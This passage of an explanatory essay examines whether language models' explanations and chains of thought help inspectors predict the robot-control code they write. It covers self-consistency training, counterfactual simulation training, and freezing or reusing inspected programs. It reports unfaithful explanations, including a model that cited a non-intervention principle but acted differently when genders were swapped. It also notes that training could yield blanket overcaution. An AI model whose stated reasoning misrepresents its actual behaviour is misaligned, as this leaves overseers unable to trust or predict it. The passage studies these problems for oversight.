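For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 0.3 because it removes 30% of the errors. The models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer.

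But in 5 to 15% of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, explaining that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, so that continuing straight would kill four women, it chose to swerve into the men.

An inspector who reads only the cup program is like someone predicting without an explanation, so these results suggest that the model's reasoning would help the inspector guess what the model would write for a similar request. But the tasks had two possible answers, while a request for robot code has many, and Chen and colleagues leave such open-ended tasks to future work. An inspector could partly avoid this difficulty by predicting only whether the new program will contain the rule.

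The reasoning may also change with the request. In one example from *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), rewording a scheduling problem led the model to reason differently and write code with a different structure, so the reasoning behind the first program did not help predict the second. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found many behaviours in reasoning models that were hard to explain even with a visible chain of thought.

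### Training models to match their explanations

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for self-consistency. Ordinary training judges each response separately. They propose to judge groups of related responses as well, using a function $\phi$ that is 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they aren't. One version of the training objective is

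$$\max_{\theta}\; J(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $J$ is the ordinary objective, $x_{1:n}$ are related prompts and $y_{1:n}$ are the model's responses. The number $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

To apply this to chain of thought, developers change whatever the model called decisive in its reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model reasons that it is adding the 0.5 m rule because people are in the kitchen, and the developers then describe an empty kitchen. If the model still writes the rule, its behaviour doesn't match its reasoning, and $\phi$ is −1. Training could remove the mismatch by changing the reasoning or by making the model drop the rule, so greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean safer programs.

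Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model might also become consistent in useless ways, for example by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They would therefore keep the ordinary objective alongside the new one.

Results from related training are mixed. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), Hase and Potts try to make a model's reasoning more useful for predicting its answers to altered questions. Karvonen and colleagues report that one method from that work gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. They had more success training models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. As they point out, anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes. The improvement carried over to new behaviours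 and new sources of prompts. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker results.

### Freezing the program

Engineers can avoid the question of what the model would write for other inputs by freezing the program, as in the 240 real-robot trials in *ACE-CaP-0*. Once the robot runs a fixed file, the model writes nothing more for that deployment, so neither what it would have written for another request nor any update to the model affects the arm.

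However, a robot running a frozen program can do only what that program covers. The frozen cup program can handle a fourth cup or a different table, but not a request to clear the plates. Someone would have to get a new program from the model and inspect it, because it might not contain the 0.5 m rule even though the cup program did. Engineers can avoid some of this work by making the type of object an input, so that one inspected program clears either cups or plates and applies the rule to both.

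They can also keep a library of approved programs. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) notes that storing and reusing a model's responses would make repeated runs deterministic. A robot could reuse a stored program whenever it received a request it had handled before. But a request for "the mugs" won't match a stored request for "the cups" word for word, so something has to decide whether the two mean the same. If a language model decides, its choice may again vary with the wording, although it can choose only among programs that someone has inspected.
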